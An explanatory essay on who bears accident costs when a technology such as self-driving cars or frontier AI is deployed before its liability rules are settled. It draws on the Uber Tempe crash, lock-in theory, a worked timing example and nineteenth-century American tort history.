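# What happens when a technology is deployed before its liability rules are settled

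## What liability rules decide, and what it means for them to be unsettled

Liability rules determine who bears the cost of an accident. When a machine injures someone, the injured person and the family bear the medical bills and lost wages unless a legal rule shifts them to someone else, such as the person who ran the machine, the company that built it, an insurer, or the state. The resulting division of costs is the liability allocation. Much of this shifting happens through tort law, which allows people to sue whoever harmed them even if they never had a contract with that person. In Lecture III of *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes distinguished contractual liability, which the parties largely fix by agreement, from tort liability, which does not depend on the wrongdoer's agreement.

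Who pays also affects how many accidents happen, because a company that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to spend money preventing them. Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who took it as axiomatic in 1970 that accident law exists chiefly to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

New technologies tend to reach the public before courts or legislatures have worked out how liability rules apply to them. Railways and motor cars did, and so has frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In the meantime, businesses invest, insurers set prices and people get hurt. History can partly show whether deploying a technology before the rules are settled lastingly fixes who bears the losses, and whether the result favours the industry or the people it injures.

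### One accident, six rules

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride company Uber had converted the car from a Volvo SUV and was testing it with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

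The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its operators poorly, that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department had done too little to oversee testing. Four parties had contributed to the death, and Volvo had built the underlying car. Liability rules decide who should pay Herzberg's husband and daughter.

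Under negligence, a person is liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay on the history of American liability, explains that the usual test is what a reasonable person would have done. The family would have had a strong case against the operator, since a reasonable person in charge of an experimental car watches the road. An employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so the family could have sued Uber as well, and the company's weak supervision was a separate ground for suing it. Herzberg's own conduct would have weakened the family's case. Under the older American rule, almost any fault on the victim's part could defeat a claim, but most states now reduce the award by the victim's share of the fault.

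Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Germany applies this rule to road accidents. Section 7 of its *Road Traffic Act* makes the vehicle's "holder", roughly the person or firm that keeps and runs it, liable for deaths and injuries unless force majeure caused the accident. If the crash had happened in Germany, Uber would have owed compensation without proof that it was at fault, though a court could have reduced the sum for Herzberg's own fault. The driver is also liable unless she shows that she was not at fault, which Uber's operator could hardly have done. The Act excludes anyone active in operating the vehicle from section 7's protection, so the operator could not have used it if the crash had injured her.

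Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm done by defective products. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one item, such as a badly cast brake part. A design defect affects every item built to the same plan. The Tempe car looks like a design case, because Uber's engineers had deliberately left emergency braking to a human. For some decades American courts applied strict liability to both kinds of defect. Since the American Law Institute restated the law in 1998, Hyperdimensional notes, courts have tended to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to a negligence test. Uber might have argued that it had never sold the car. Product liability grew up around goods on the market, and a court could have found that it didn't cover a company's own prototype.

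An immunity bars certain kinds of claims against certain kinds of defendants. Florida Senate's *Exemption from liability for manufacturer when third party converts vehicle* (2024), the current text of a state law dating from 2012, gives immunity to the original maker of a car that someone else has converted into an autonomous vehicle, unless the defect was there from the start. A Florida court would therefore have had to dismiss Volvo from any suit over Uber's equipment. This would have made little difference to the family, because Uber could pay and makers usually already have a defence when someone else's alteration caused the harm. It would have mattered much more if a small firm with no money or insurance had done the conversion.

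A liability cap limits the damages a defendant can be made to pay. The German Act combines a cap with strict liability, a common bargain in accident law that gives victims an easier claim in return for less money. The cap is €5 million in total for all the people killed or injured in one event, or €10 million if an automated driving function covered by the Act caused the damage. One pedestrian's death would probably not come near either figure. But if a car driving itself ran into a crowd and did €20 million of bodily harm, each victim's strict-liability claim would be halved, because the Act spreads the maximum proportionally. Victims who want more have to rely on other German provisions that impose wider liability, and under the ordinary civil law that generally means proving fault.

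New Zealand has taken that bargain furthest. Under no-fault compensation, victims receive payment from insurance or a fund without proving that anyone was careless, and New Zealand has run a national scheme of this kind since the mid-1970s. ACC, the corporation that runs it, confirms in *If you're a visitor injured in New Zealand* that the scheme covers visitors as well as residents. Community Law's *Overview of the ACC scheme* lists treatment, weekly payments for lost income, rehabilitation and lump sums for permanent disability among the benefits. In return, the scheme took away the right to sue over the injuries it covers, except for exemplary damages, which punish blatant and reckless behaviour. If Herzberg had died in Auckland, Uber would have owed her family no ordinary damages. Mondaq's *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury* reports that the community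 funds the payments regardless of fault. In *Allen & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*, a manufacturer facing injury claims in an English court argued that New Zealand's bar on suing defeated the claims.

Depending on the liability rules, Uber, its operator, or the public could have had to pay, or the family could have borne part of the cost, even though the engineering facts would have been the same in every case.

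### Unsettled is not lawless

No court decided which of these answers was right for Tempe. Eleven days after the crash, the family's lawyer announced that the matter was resolved. She did not reveal the terms, according to Vanian (2018) in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. The agreement ended a potential legal battle over the first death caused by an autonomous vehicle, according to The Star's *Uber reaches settlement with family of autonomous vehicle victim* (2018), and it also ended the chance of a precedent. Prosecutors made decisions about criminal liability, which is separate from compensation. One found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part (KQED, *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car*, 2019), and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup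 driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

Arizona law nevertheless applied to that car from its first mile. Uber presumably settled with the family because it could have lost. Hyperdimensional makes the same point about AI, which is open to liability today whether or not a legislature passes new laws. But a new machine has no agreed place among the existing legal categories, and the choice of category can decide the case. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, considers comparing the self-driving car to elevators, autopilots and human beings, then argues for horses, which also perceive and interpret the world around them. A court that treats the car like a human driver will examine how well it drove, while a court that treats it like a horse will look at the owner and what the owner knew about its habits.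 Judges also had to fit cars into existing categories when cars were new. A later California opinion, reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, quotes *Nason v. West*, a New York case of 1900 about a horse frightened by a motor carriage, in which the court applied the old law of nuisance and declined to call the carriage a nuisance.

Several scholars think existing tort law will fit new technology more easily than it seems. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, disputes what he describes as an emerging consensus that robots will strain the doctrines of negligence and design defect. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect far-reaching AI litigation, state by state, and argue that conventional tort principles, or slightly modified ones, can resolve many of its problems. They may well be right about doctrine, but that does not by itself settle who bears the loss. Every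 rule that an American court would have needed in Tempe was familiar, yet it was still unclear how the court would have divided the loss among Uber, the operator and Herzberg.

The unsettled period runs from a technology's first public use until a statute or a stable line of cases fixes how liability is divided. It can end for one party and continue for others. In 2012, Florida settled the original carmaker's liability for converted cars but left the converter's unsettled.

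While liability rules are unsettled, losses tend to stay with the victims because they fall on victims first. Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, looked at the early treatment of cars, aeroplanes, radio and television, and Tasers, and found that uncertainty can hold down the number of claims for a long time. Injured people and their lawyers do not know whether there is a case. An American injury lawyer who earns a share of the winnings has little reason to spend two years on a claim that no court has yet recognised. Graham adds that early adopters have a harder time recovering damages than later, mainstream users. Fewer claims also lead to fewer rulings, which prolongs the uncertainty.

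### Three orders of events

Most familiarly, a technology is deployed first and courts settle liability later, as happened with American product liability. According to Hyperdimensional, contracts governed most questions of responsibility until the middle of the twentieth century, when a group of judges and scholars, responding to mass production, extended strict liability to products with almost no legislative votes. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that limits written into a contract did not protect a seller from strict liability. The essay regards this change as a failure and blames it for scarce vaccines and unaffordable insurance, though others would dispute that. Whatever its merits, the change came after factories had been making consumer goods for decades under rules that mostly favoured them.

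In the second sequence, a legislature enacts a liability shield before accidents have happened or courts have ruled. Florida passed its law six years before Herzberg's death. Federal law can provide a broader shield by displacing state law, which is called pre-emption. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes commentators who expected a flood of injury claims and recommended that the federal government displace state tort suits over self-driving cars. Johnson considers this unwarranted. Graham's history supports Johnson, at least for a technology's early years, when the usual problem has been too few claims.

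The last possibility is to enact full liability rules before use begins. Germany did so for automated cars in 2017, while they were still some way from general sale. The legislature added the new provisions to a road traffic act first enacted in 1909 (Magnus, 2020). According to *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (2018), they mainly preserved the existing combination of strict liability and insurance. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that they also doubled the liability cap for automated driving. A German family in the Herzbergs' position would have known on the day of the accident whom to claim from.

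Scholars disagree about which order is safest. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that early statutes entrench the companies already in the market, which help to write them, and that judges do better by applying general principles case by case. But courts can also settle a question early and badly. Graham reports that the first cases about a new technology are often unlike later ones, yet the rules they produce are surprisingly persistent, and that comparisons based on outward form become less useful over time.

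### What counts as lock-in

The idea of lock-in comes from the economics of technology. A standard example, given in the Economic History Association's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, is railway gauge. Companies building new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another, and converting later was expensive. Liability is locked in when an early allocation persists after the reasons for it have gone, because deployment has made it hard to change. The obvious obstacles are investments, insurance contracts and lobbies built around the old rule.

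The persistence of an early choice does little, by itself, to show that the choice was a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that their fellow economists often treat evidence for a weak claim about path dependence as evidence for a strong one. They distinguish three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, like parting one's hair on the left for life. In the second, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known so at the time. In the third, people knew of a better, feasible alternative and failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that the third degree is common. They also count the cost of changing institutions, so leaving a regrettable rule alone may be sensible. Lock-in, as used here, can cover such a case because it concerns why a rule survives, not whether reform would be worth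 the trouble.

Three tests follow, and each historical case has to face all of them.

1. Did the first allocation last? What counts is who actually paid, whatever happened to the wording of the law. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, concludes that American courts replaced an older strict liability with negligence as railways and industrial machines spread. If so, the allocation in force when the machines arrived did not survive them.

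2. Had the conditions that justified it changed? Gifford's model supplies a usable checklist: how often the technology injures people, how severely, how hard it is to prove a claim, and how useful society finds the technology. If these have hardly moved, an old rule may simply still be a suitable one.

3. Did the deployed industry keep it in place, rather than its merits or the general slowness of law? This is the hardest to establish, since industries defend the rules they like by praising their merits. The best evidence is a serious attempt at reform and a record of who defeated it. Germany's decision in 2017 points the other way: lawmakers reopened the question for a new kind of car and chose strict liability again. Even there a sceptic could say that a century of motor insurance had made any other choice awkward.

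The German case also shows that an early allocation need not favour industry. Florida's shield protects a manufacturer, whereas the rule Germany has kept from its 1909 Act puts the cost of a crash on the car's keeper and does not require the pedestrian to prove fault. If deployment does make allocations hard to change, rules that are generous to victims could be as hard to undo as rules that protect industry.

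## What theory predicts about timing

The best-known reason to worry about the order of events comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people need to know about them and be able to change the technology. They seldom have both at once, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, in a sentence reproduced in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Once the harms are clear, other technologies have developed around the first, and altering one means altering the rest. In Collingridge's example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded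 petrol.

This dilemma is somewhat weaker when applied to liability rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, breaks the ability to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the means to build political support. A legislature has as much legal authority to change who pays thirty years after a technology is introduced as it does in the first year, though it may well have less political support. Deciding who pays also takes less foresight than deciding how to build the technology. German lawmakers could make the keepers of cars pay for accidents in 1909 without knowing what accidents cars would cause, but they did have to guess whether the cost would drive a useful technology off the market.

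Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the remedies, which include keeping several options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. Croy reasonably objects that corrigibility costs money, and if nobody can predict how bad the early mistakes will be, nobody can say how much to spend on it. Croy also rejects the choice between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late, because forecasts improve gradually. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908. By the same reasoning, lawmakers know a good deal about self-driving cars, which have most of their accidents in the same places and with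 the same victims as ordinary cars.

### Why an early rule might stick

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a small early lead can become permanent. In Puffert's numerical version of his basic model, people arrive one after another and choose between technique A and technique B. Before anyone has adopted either, some people get 10 from A and 8 from B, and the others get 8 from A and 10 from B. Each technique's value rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. At first everyone follows their own taste and the totals drift by chance. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A, so everyone chooses it from then on.

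Arthur also considered a case where, unlike in that model, one technique is better overall. Suppose A starts at 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after, because B stays at 4 without adopters. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but with as many adopters B would have been worth 31. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that whoever owned B could sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money later. Puffert answers that people often can't foresee which technique will turn out better, and so don't know which one to subsidise.

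Liability rules plausibly have increasing returns too. Each insurance policy and supply contract written around a rule makes it more convenient to keep. The Liebowitz and Margolis reply works less well here, because nobody owns a liability rule or can offer strict liability at a discount to its first users. The closest thing to an owner is an industry that lobbies for the rule it prefers.

Under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, judges follow earlier decisions, so a ruling this year narrows the choices open to a judge in ten years. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway finds three kinds of path dependence in such a system. First, each decision makes a similar one more likely next time, much as each adopter of a technology makes further adoption more likely in Arthur's model. Second, law changes in bursts, as species do, and only from the forms it already has. Third, the order in which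 questions reach a court can determine the answers.

A court of three judges, for example, can produce this last effect. The first judge prefers negligence to strict liability and strict liability to no liability. The second prefers strict liability, then no liability, then negligence. The third prefers no liability, then negligence, then strict liability. If the first case asks them to choose between negligence and strict liability, negligence wins two to one. If a later case sets negligence against no liability, no liability wins two to one. Had the first case set strict liability against no liability, strict liability would have won, and negligence would have beaten it later. The judges hold the same opinions either way, but injured people can sue only under the second order of cases. The outcomes differ because precedent stops the court from returning to the option it rejected first.

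Precedent may also keep judges from noticing that circumstances have changed. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, a judge who sees nothing new in a case need not justify the old rule again. Bell adds in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that how much a rule can change depends on how many other parts of the law rest on it. Hathaway suggests that courts should follow precedent less strictly where its drawbacks are especially large.

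Even Liebowitz and Margolis, the leading sceptics about harmful lock-in, treat law as a special case. In *Path Dependence*, they acknowledge that scholars who think law tends towards efficiency have had the burden of proving that precedent does not prevent this. They also point out that, unlike extinct turtles, which cannot return when conditions suit them again, people who regret a legal change can reverse it.

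Unlike these mechanisms, which favour neither side, the economist Mancur Olson's theory of interest groups predicts that industry will prevail over victims. As Dickinson summarises *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), large and scattered publics fail to organise, while small groups with a lot at stake succeed. If a liability rule would cost ten companies $100 million and save 50 million people the same sum, each company has $10 million at stake and each person has two dollars. Future accident victims are even less likely to organise, because they do not know who they are. Deployment should widen the gap, since a company with customers and employees in every district can offer a legislator more than a company with a prototype. Injury lawyers, however, are also a small group with a lot at stake, and they lobby for liability. But they have little reason to take an interest in a technology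 until claims over it pay, and Graham found that early claims are few.

### Should reliance on the old rule protect it?

Companies that have invested under one rule usually ask lawmakers to keep it, or at least to exempt what they have already built. If that argument is sound, some persistence in liability rules is sensible. Kaplow (1986) attacked it in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* and, according to Adler in *Legal Transitions*, overturned the conventional wisdom of the time.

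Suppose there is a fifty per cent chance that the government will ban a product because it proves dangerous. Investors who expect no help will invest cautiously. Investors who expect full compensation will invest as if the ban could not happen, and if it does, the money they put into the product is a real loss to society. Kaplow concludes that legal change resembles other business risks, such as a competitor's better product, and that insurance and diversified ownership handle such risks better than government relief does. Kaplow would sometimes apply a new rule to past conduct as well. In the later survey *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), this depends on whether the danger existed all along. If regulators learn that a product has always been harmful, liability for past harm gives companies the right incentive to look for danger early. If a pollutant becomes harmful only because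 farmers have introduced a new crop, past emissions did no damage, so there is no past harm for companies to be liable for.

If Kaplow is right, a company that deploys a technology before its liability rules are settled deserves no protection from the rules that follow, and routinely giving such protection would reward companies for deploying early. Kaplow also observed that American practice gives relief to those who lose from tax reform and deregulation, but not to those who lose when judges change liability rules. A company worried about the courts therefore has good reason to ask the legislature for a liability shield.

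In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) partly defends the companies by giving a case for grandfathering, which means exempting those already in an activity from a new rule. If a firm has installed a smoke scrubber that met the old standard and a better one comes along, the firm would have to buy a whole new scrubber, but society would gain only the difference between the two. Suppose a new device costs $1,000 and reduces the risk of a $500,000 accident from 10 to 8 per cent. It saves $10,000 on average, so a new firm should buy it. If an existing firm's older device already holds the risk at 8.1 per cent, the new one saves only $500 and is not worth buying. The same reasoning can favour exempting firms that started when no rule applied, as firms do when they deploy a technology before its liability rules are settled.

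Shavell limits the argument to durable precautions, such as equipment, building layouts and staff training. It does not excuse a driver from taking more care, since driving carefully takes the same effort each year whatever the driver did the year before. He also limits it to rules that judge companies against a standard, as negligence does. Under strict liability a firm pays for whatever harm it does, so it will make the right choice about replacing old equipment on its own, and lawmakers have no reason to exempt it. Shavell and Kaplow agree on this point. An industry under negligence can therefore have a respectable argument for leaving its standard of care alone, but that argument does not justify letting an industry continue to escape strict liability.

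Shavell also finds that exemptions can outlast their justification. American air-pollution law exempted old power plants for so long that owners could modify them significantly and still keep the exemption.

### The case for waiting

*The value of waiting in lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2004) treats a new law as an investment. A legislature spends effort now in the hope of benefits later. It does not know how useful the law will be, cannot recover the effort if the law turns out badly, and could usually act next year instead. Businesses face the same problem when they decide whether to build a factory. Even when a project's expected benefits exceed its costs, it may be worth delaying, because the investor can then drop it if the news is bad. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value". A legislature that only compares a law's expected benefits with its costs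 ignores option value, and so will tend to legislate too soon.

Delaying a law also forgoes the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. Two extensions in the article complicate the timing decision. Lawmakers may learn from enacting a law, and politicians may value the present more than their voters do. Fagan and Khan also consider the public's own precautions. They find that where these and government action reinforce each other, lawmakers can discourage private precautions by acting too early or too late.

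Legislators can choose how much of a law to decide in advance, as well as whether to have one. Kaplow, whose 1992 article is the usual reference on this subject, defines a rule as a law that settles its content before people act, and a standard as a law that leaves the content to a court afterwards. A list of banned chemicals is a rule, while a ban on releasing "hazardous" chemicals is a standard, because a judge decides later which ones count. Negligence is also a standard. A rule costs more to write, but that cost is borne once, whereas a standard costs more each time a company seeks advice or a court hears a case. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often in much the same way, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. The use of a new technology is usually rare or varied at first, and becomes frequent and more uniform if the technology succeeds. On this account a legislature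 should start with a standard and write rules as the accidents become familiar.

When courts set precedents, they turn a standard into a partial rule. Kaplow objects that many precedents come years after lawyers first identified the question, when judges often know little more than anyone knew at the outset. Commissioning a study may be a better way to learn than waiting for a suitable accident to reach court. Meanwhile, companies have to guess what the standard requires. Under negligence, a little more care can free a defendant from all liability, so uncertainty about the standard may push companies to take excessive care, as critics say it does with doctors. Very great uncertainty can instead lead them to take too little.

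Dickinson prefers judges and broadly worded law to early statutes, partly because of ossification, the tendency of rule-making to become so slow and burdensome that officials stop updating their rules. His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers who broke into government computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet and let private parties sue under it. Employers and prosecutors could then argue that a worker who broke an office computer policy had broken federal law. The Supreme Court did not narrow the Act until 2021.

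The case partly supports Dickinson, because the statute outlasted the conditions Congress wrote it for and took decades to correct. But it also weakens his argument, because most of the trouble came from the vague phrase "exceeds authorized access", and a vague phrase that courts must interpret later is much closer to a standard than to a rule. Kaplow also doubts that rules are slow to change. Tax and environmental law consist largely of detailed rules, and legislators and agencies revise them often.

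Dickinson's example of established companies shaping a statute is California's 2018 consumer privacy act. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative, and legislators hurried to pass a law to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists. The law had vague definitions and compliance costs that large firms could bear more easily than small ones. This is a good example of capture but a poor one of acting too early, because Google and Facebook were already among the largest companies in the world, and their influence over the bill came from the size they had reached while no such law existed. If concentrated interests shape statutes, as Olson's theory predicts, waiting gives them time to grow. Dickinson would answer that courts are harder to lobby than legislatures. That is probably true, but an industry unhappy with the courts can still lobby the legislature.

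Leaving matters to the courts also treats old and new technologies differently. Courts often judge care by custom, or what others in the trade usually do. In *Torts and innovation*, Parchomovsky (2008) and his co-author Alex Stein imagine a doctor who invents a way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries. Out of a thousand patients, the new method injures 20 and the customary one injures 50. Doctors who follow custom may defeat all 50 claims, while the inventor may have to pay all 20. Parchomovsky and Stein conclude that tort law taxes innovators, and that inventors respond by making small improvements to familiar methods. They propose either dropping the special status of custom and weighing costs against benefits directly, or giving worthy innovations the same protection as custom.

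This is hard to reconcile with Graham's finding that victims of new technologies bring few claims. Both could be true if defendants who use new technology lose the cases that reach court, but few cases do. The argument also implies that custom counts against a technology while it is new and in its favour once most of the trade has adopted it. Companies that deploy early and widely can therefore help to set the standard by which courts will later judge them.

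In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity across many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous, with society learning about the danger over time. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage. Liability would make them bear more of it, so while the rules are unsettled, companies have too little reason to slow down. Slower adoption would also leave less to undo if lawmakers later decide that the industry should pay.

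### Putting numbers on the choice

In a simple example that combines these arguments, a legislature must decide whether developers of a new technology should pay for the accidents it causes. It thinks the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and one year of use will reveal which. Having the wrong rule costs society 10 a year. Leaving the question open for the first year costs 4, because some victims go without compensation and insurers have to guess. If it then turns out that developers should not pay, the legislature can say so at no further cost. If they should, it has to impose liability on an industry that is already in business, at a cost of K, which covers the political fight, rewriting contracts and replacing equipment.

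The legislature could instead impose liability at once. Half the time this is right and costs nothing, but otherwise it costs 10 for a year under the wrong rule and 2 more to relax it. The legislature could also grant immunity at once, as Florida did for the makers of converted cars.

| Choice in year one | Loss if developers should pay | Loss if they should not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
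| Wait | 4 + K | 4 | 4 + K/2 |
| Impose liability | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Grant immunity | 10 + K | 0 | 5 + K/2 |

Waiting is better than imposing liability now when 4 + K/2 is less than 6, or K is below 4. A legislature that expects imposing liability later to cost more than that should therefore impose it now. If relaxing the rule costs 20 instead of 2, perhaps because a system of insurance and litigation has grown up around it, the expected loss from imposing liability now rises to 15. Waiting is then better for any K below 22, even though beliefs about the technology are the same. In both cases, the expected loss from immunity is 1 higher than from waiting, whatever the value of K.

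The best timing also depends on the legislature's initial beliefs. With relaxation at 2, if it thinks the chance that developers should pay is above two in three, it should impose liability immediately, even if K is zero.

The speed of learning also matters. The example assumes that a year of use reveals the truth under any rule, but if early liability kept the product off the market, nobody would learn much from it. If the wrong rule then lasted two years instead of one, the expected loss from imposing liability would rise from 6 to 11, and waiting would be better for any K below 14. If liability instead sped up learning because lawsuits forced companies to disclose what they know, while an unsettled question took two years to resolve, waiting would cost at least 8, and imposing liability would be better at any K.

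The example also assumes that lawmakers correct a mistake once they see it. But if the technology had only one more year of use ahead of it, they would keep a rule that costs 10 a year rather than pay 20 to relax it, and Liebowitz and Margolis would not call that choice inefficient.

The prediction about timing therefore depends almost entirely on K, the cost of tightening liability, and on the cost of relaxing it, and the theories disagree about which is larger. Olson's argument implies that K is larger, since making an organised industry pay is harder than relieving it of a burden. Precedent could make either change hard, depending on which rule the courts adopted first. Relaxing liability may also meet resistance from groups that benefit from it, including lawyers who earn their living from claims and insurers who sell cover against them. A large company may even prefer to keep a liability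 rule that its smaller competitors cannot afford. Germany's strict rule for cars has lasted a long time, but it is only one case, and its survival does not show how hard it would have been to relax. Aviation allows a more direct comparison, because lawmakers there retreated from both a strict early rule and a protective one.

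## What court records show about railways, boilers and factories

Railways, steamboats and factories spread across the United States long before aeroplanes, and the people they injured brought many claims that ended in state supreme courts. Historians who have read those decisions disagree about whether the judges favoured the new industries.

Morton Horwitz's *The Transformation of American Law* (1977) makes the best-known case that judges changed liability rules to "provide substantial subsidies" for economic development, a phrase that Kaczorowski (1990) quotes in *The Common-Law Background of Nineteenth-Century Tort Law*. On Horwitz's account, American law in 1800 presumed that whoever caused harm should pay for it. "Negligence" in the older cases meant failing to perform a duty that a person already had under a contract, a statute or an office, whatever the reason for the failure. During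 the first half of the nineteenth century, judges began to require proof of carelessness.

Suppose a railway's trains do $100,000 of harm a year, $30,000 of it caused by careless employees. Under strict liability, the railway pays the full $100,000. Under negligence, it pays only $30,000, and the people it injures bear the other $70,000, in effect subsidizing the railway.

Two accidents with sticks show how the law changed. Gifford, who agrees with Horwitz that the older rule was strict, quotes an English judge from 1466. The judge said that if a man raised his stick to fend off an attacker and hit someone behind him, he would have to pay, although he had acted lawfully and had not meant to do it. In *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), a man raised a stick to part two fighting dogs and hit the other dog's owner in the eye. The highest court of Massachusetts held that he owed nothing unless the injured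 man could prove carelessness, a rule that also applied to railways.

### Reading every case

Gary Schwartz doubted Horwitz's account and tested it against court opinions. For a 1981 *Yale Law Journal* article, he read every nineteenth-century tort opinion of the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California. California had hardly any before 1860, so for a 1989 article he read the opinions of South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware from 1800 to 1860.

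Rabin (2002), in *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, reviews both studies. Schwartz found no rule of strict liability in New Hampshire's cases from before 1850. He also found little sign that judges were lenient towards industry afterwards. They held railways and mills to a demanding standard of care, and were reluctant to reject a claim because of the victim's own carelessness without leaving the question to the jury. Common carriers, the firms that transport people or goods for the public, sometimes owed a duty somewhere between negligence and strict liability. Schwartz concluded that the courts generally protected victims, except for injured workers and people harmed by governments.

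His choice of states is open to question. He seems to have thought earlier historians paid too much attention to New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, but those were industrial states, and California industrialised late. Rabin does not think this invalidates the study, since no group of states would have been obviously representative. Peter Karsten, who criticises Horwitz in *Heart Versus Head* (1997), also found that plaintiffs did not face new obstacles under negligence.

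An article in American Heritage, however, reports that nearly half of all negligence cases decided through 1896 involved railways, and that the railways usually won. This can be true even if Schwartz is right. A railway might receive 100 claims, 60 of them good, settle 50 of the good ones out of court and fight the rest. It would then win 40 of the 50 cases that went to court, even though the law favoured the victims in most of the original claims. The railways' win rate is therefore weak evidence of how generous the law was. Lawsuits by injured workers, who did badly by every historian's account, would also have raised that rate.

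Scholars dispute the strict rule that Horwitz takes as his starting point. Kaczorowski argues that courts had established liability for fault by the eighteenth century, before industrialisation, and that English and American judges applied much the same principles for two hundred years. Courts did hold some defendants strictly liable, including carriers of goods, who were responsible for nearly any loss or damage. In *Dale v. Hall* (1750), rats gnawed holes in a ship and the water that came in rusted a cargo of metal goods. The court held the shipmaster liable even though he proved that he had taken all possible care. But as early as 1374, an English chief justice had said that a farrier who did all he could for a horse should not be liable if it failed to recover. Kaczorowski doubts that anyone will ever establish whether tort liability for personal injuries began as strict or fault-based.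 Schwartz later accepted that negligence had become a formal legal category only by the middle of the nineteenth century.

### Claims that nobody brought

The dispute matters less than it seems to for the question of who paid, because few injured Americans collected anything under either rule before about 1840. Gifford gives several reasons. Many accidents happened on farms and in homes and were caused by relatives who had no money. Lawyers had to choose between two forms of action, one for harm that an act caused directly and one for harm it caused indirectly, and a lawyer who chose the wrong one lost the case for good. Judges usually considered it illegal for a lawyer to work for a share of the winnings.

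One obstacle to injury claims was a rule that barred the parties to a lawsuit from testifying. A passenger whose stagecoach had overturned could not tell the court what had happened, but in many states the coach company's employees could. States began to repeal the rule in 1848, and 31 had done so by the 1880s. Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, whose research Gifford discusses, found that injury claims rose sharply only one or two decades after railways and streetcars had become the main means of urban transport. They attribute the delay partly to the rule. It dated from about 1600, so it was not created to protect railways, but it spared them a good deal of litigation during their first decades.

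If courts did apply strict liability in 1800, victims received little money from it. They already bore most of their own losses when the railways arrived, and many still did under negligence rules.

Rabin's main objection to Schwartz concerns injuries that never led to a case. Saws and ladders surely broke in 1870 as they do now, yet Schwartz found hardly any claims over defective products. The likely reason is an English decision, *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), in which a coach driver tried to sue the man who had contracted to keep the coach in repair. The court threw out the claim because the driver was not a party to that contract. American courts followed the rule, with an exception for "imminently dangerous" goods. Lawyers would have seen no point in suing a factory over an injury from its product unless their client had bought the product directly from it.

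New York's highest court abandoned the restriction in 1916, in a case about a car. The rule had lasted 74 years, while manufacturers went from selling locally to selling across the country through chains of dealers. It is perhaps the clearest example from this period of a rule outliving its circumstances, but there is little evidence that manufacturers had to defend it. Rabin thinks judges saw contract as a settled body of law and tort as an ill-defined one, so they preferred to treat product injuries as contract problems. If he is right, the rule lasted because of habits of legal thought, not because it was locked in.

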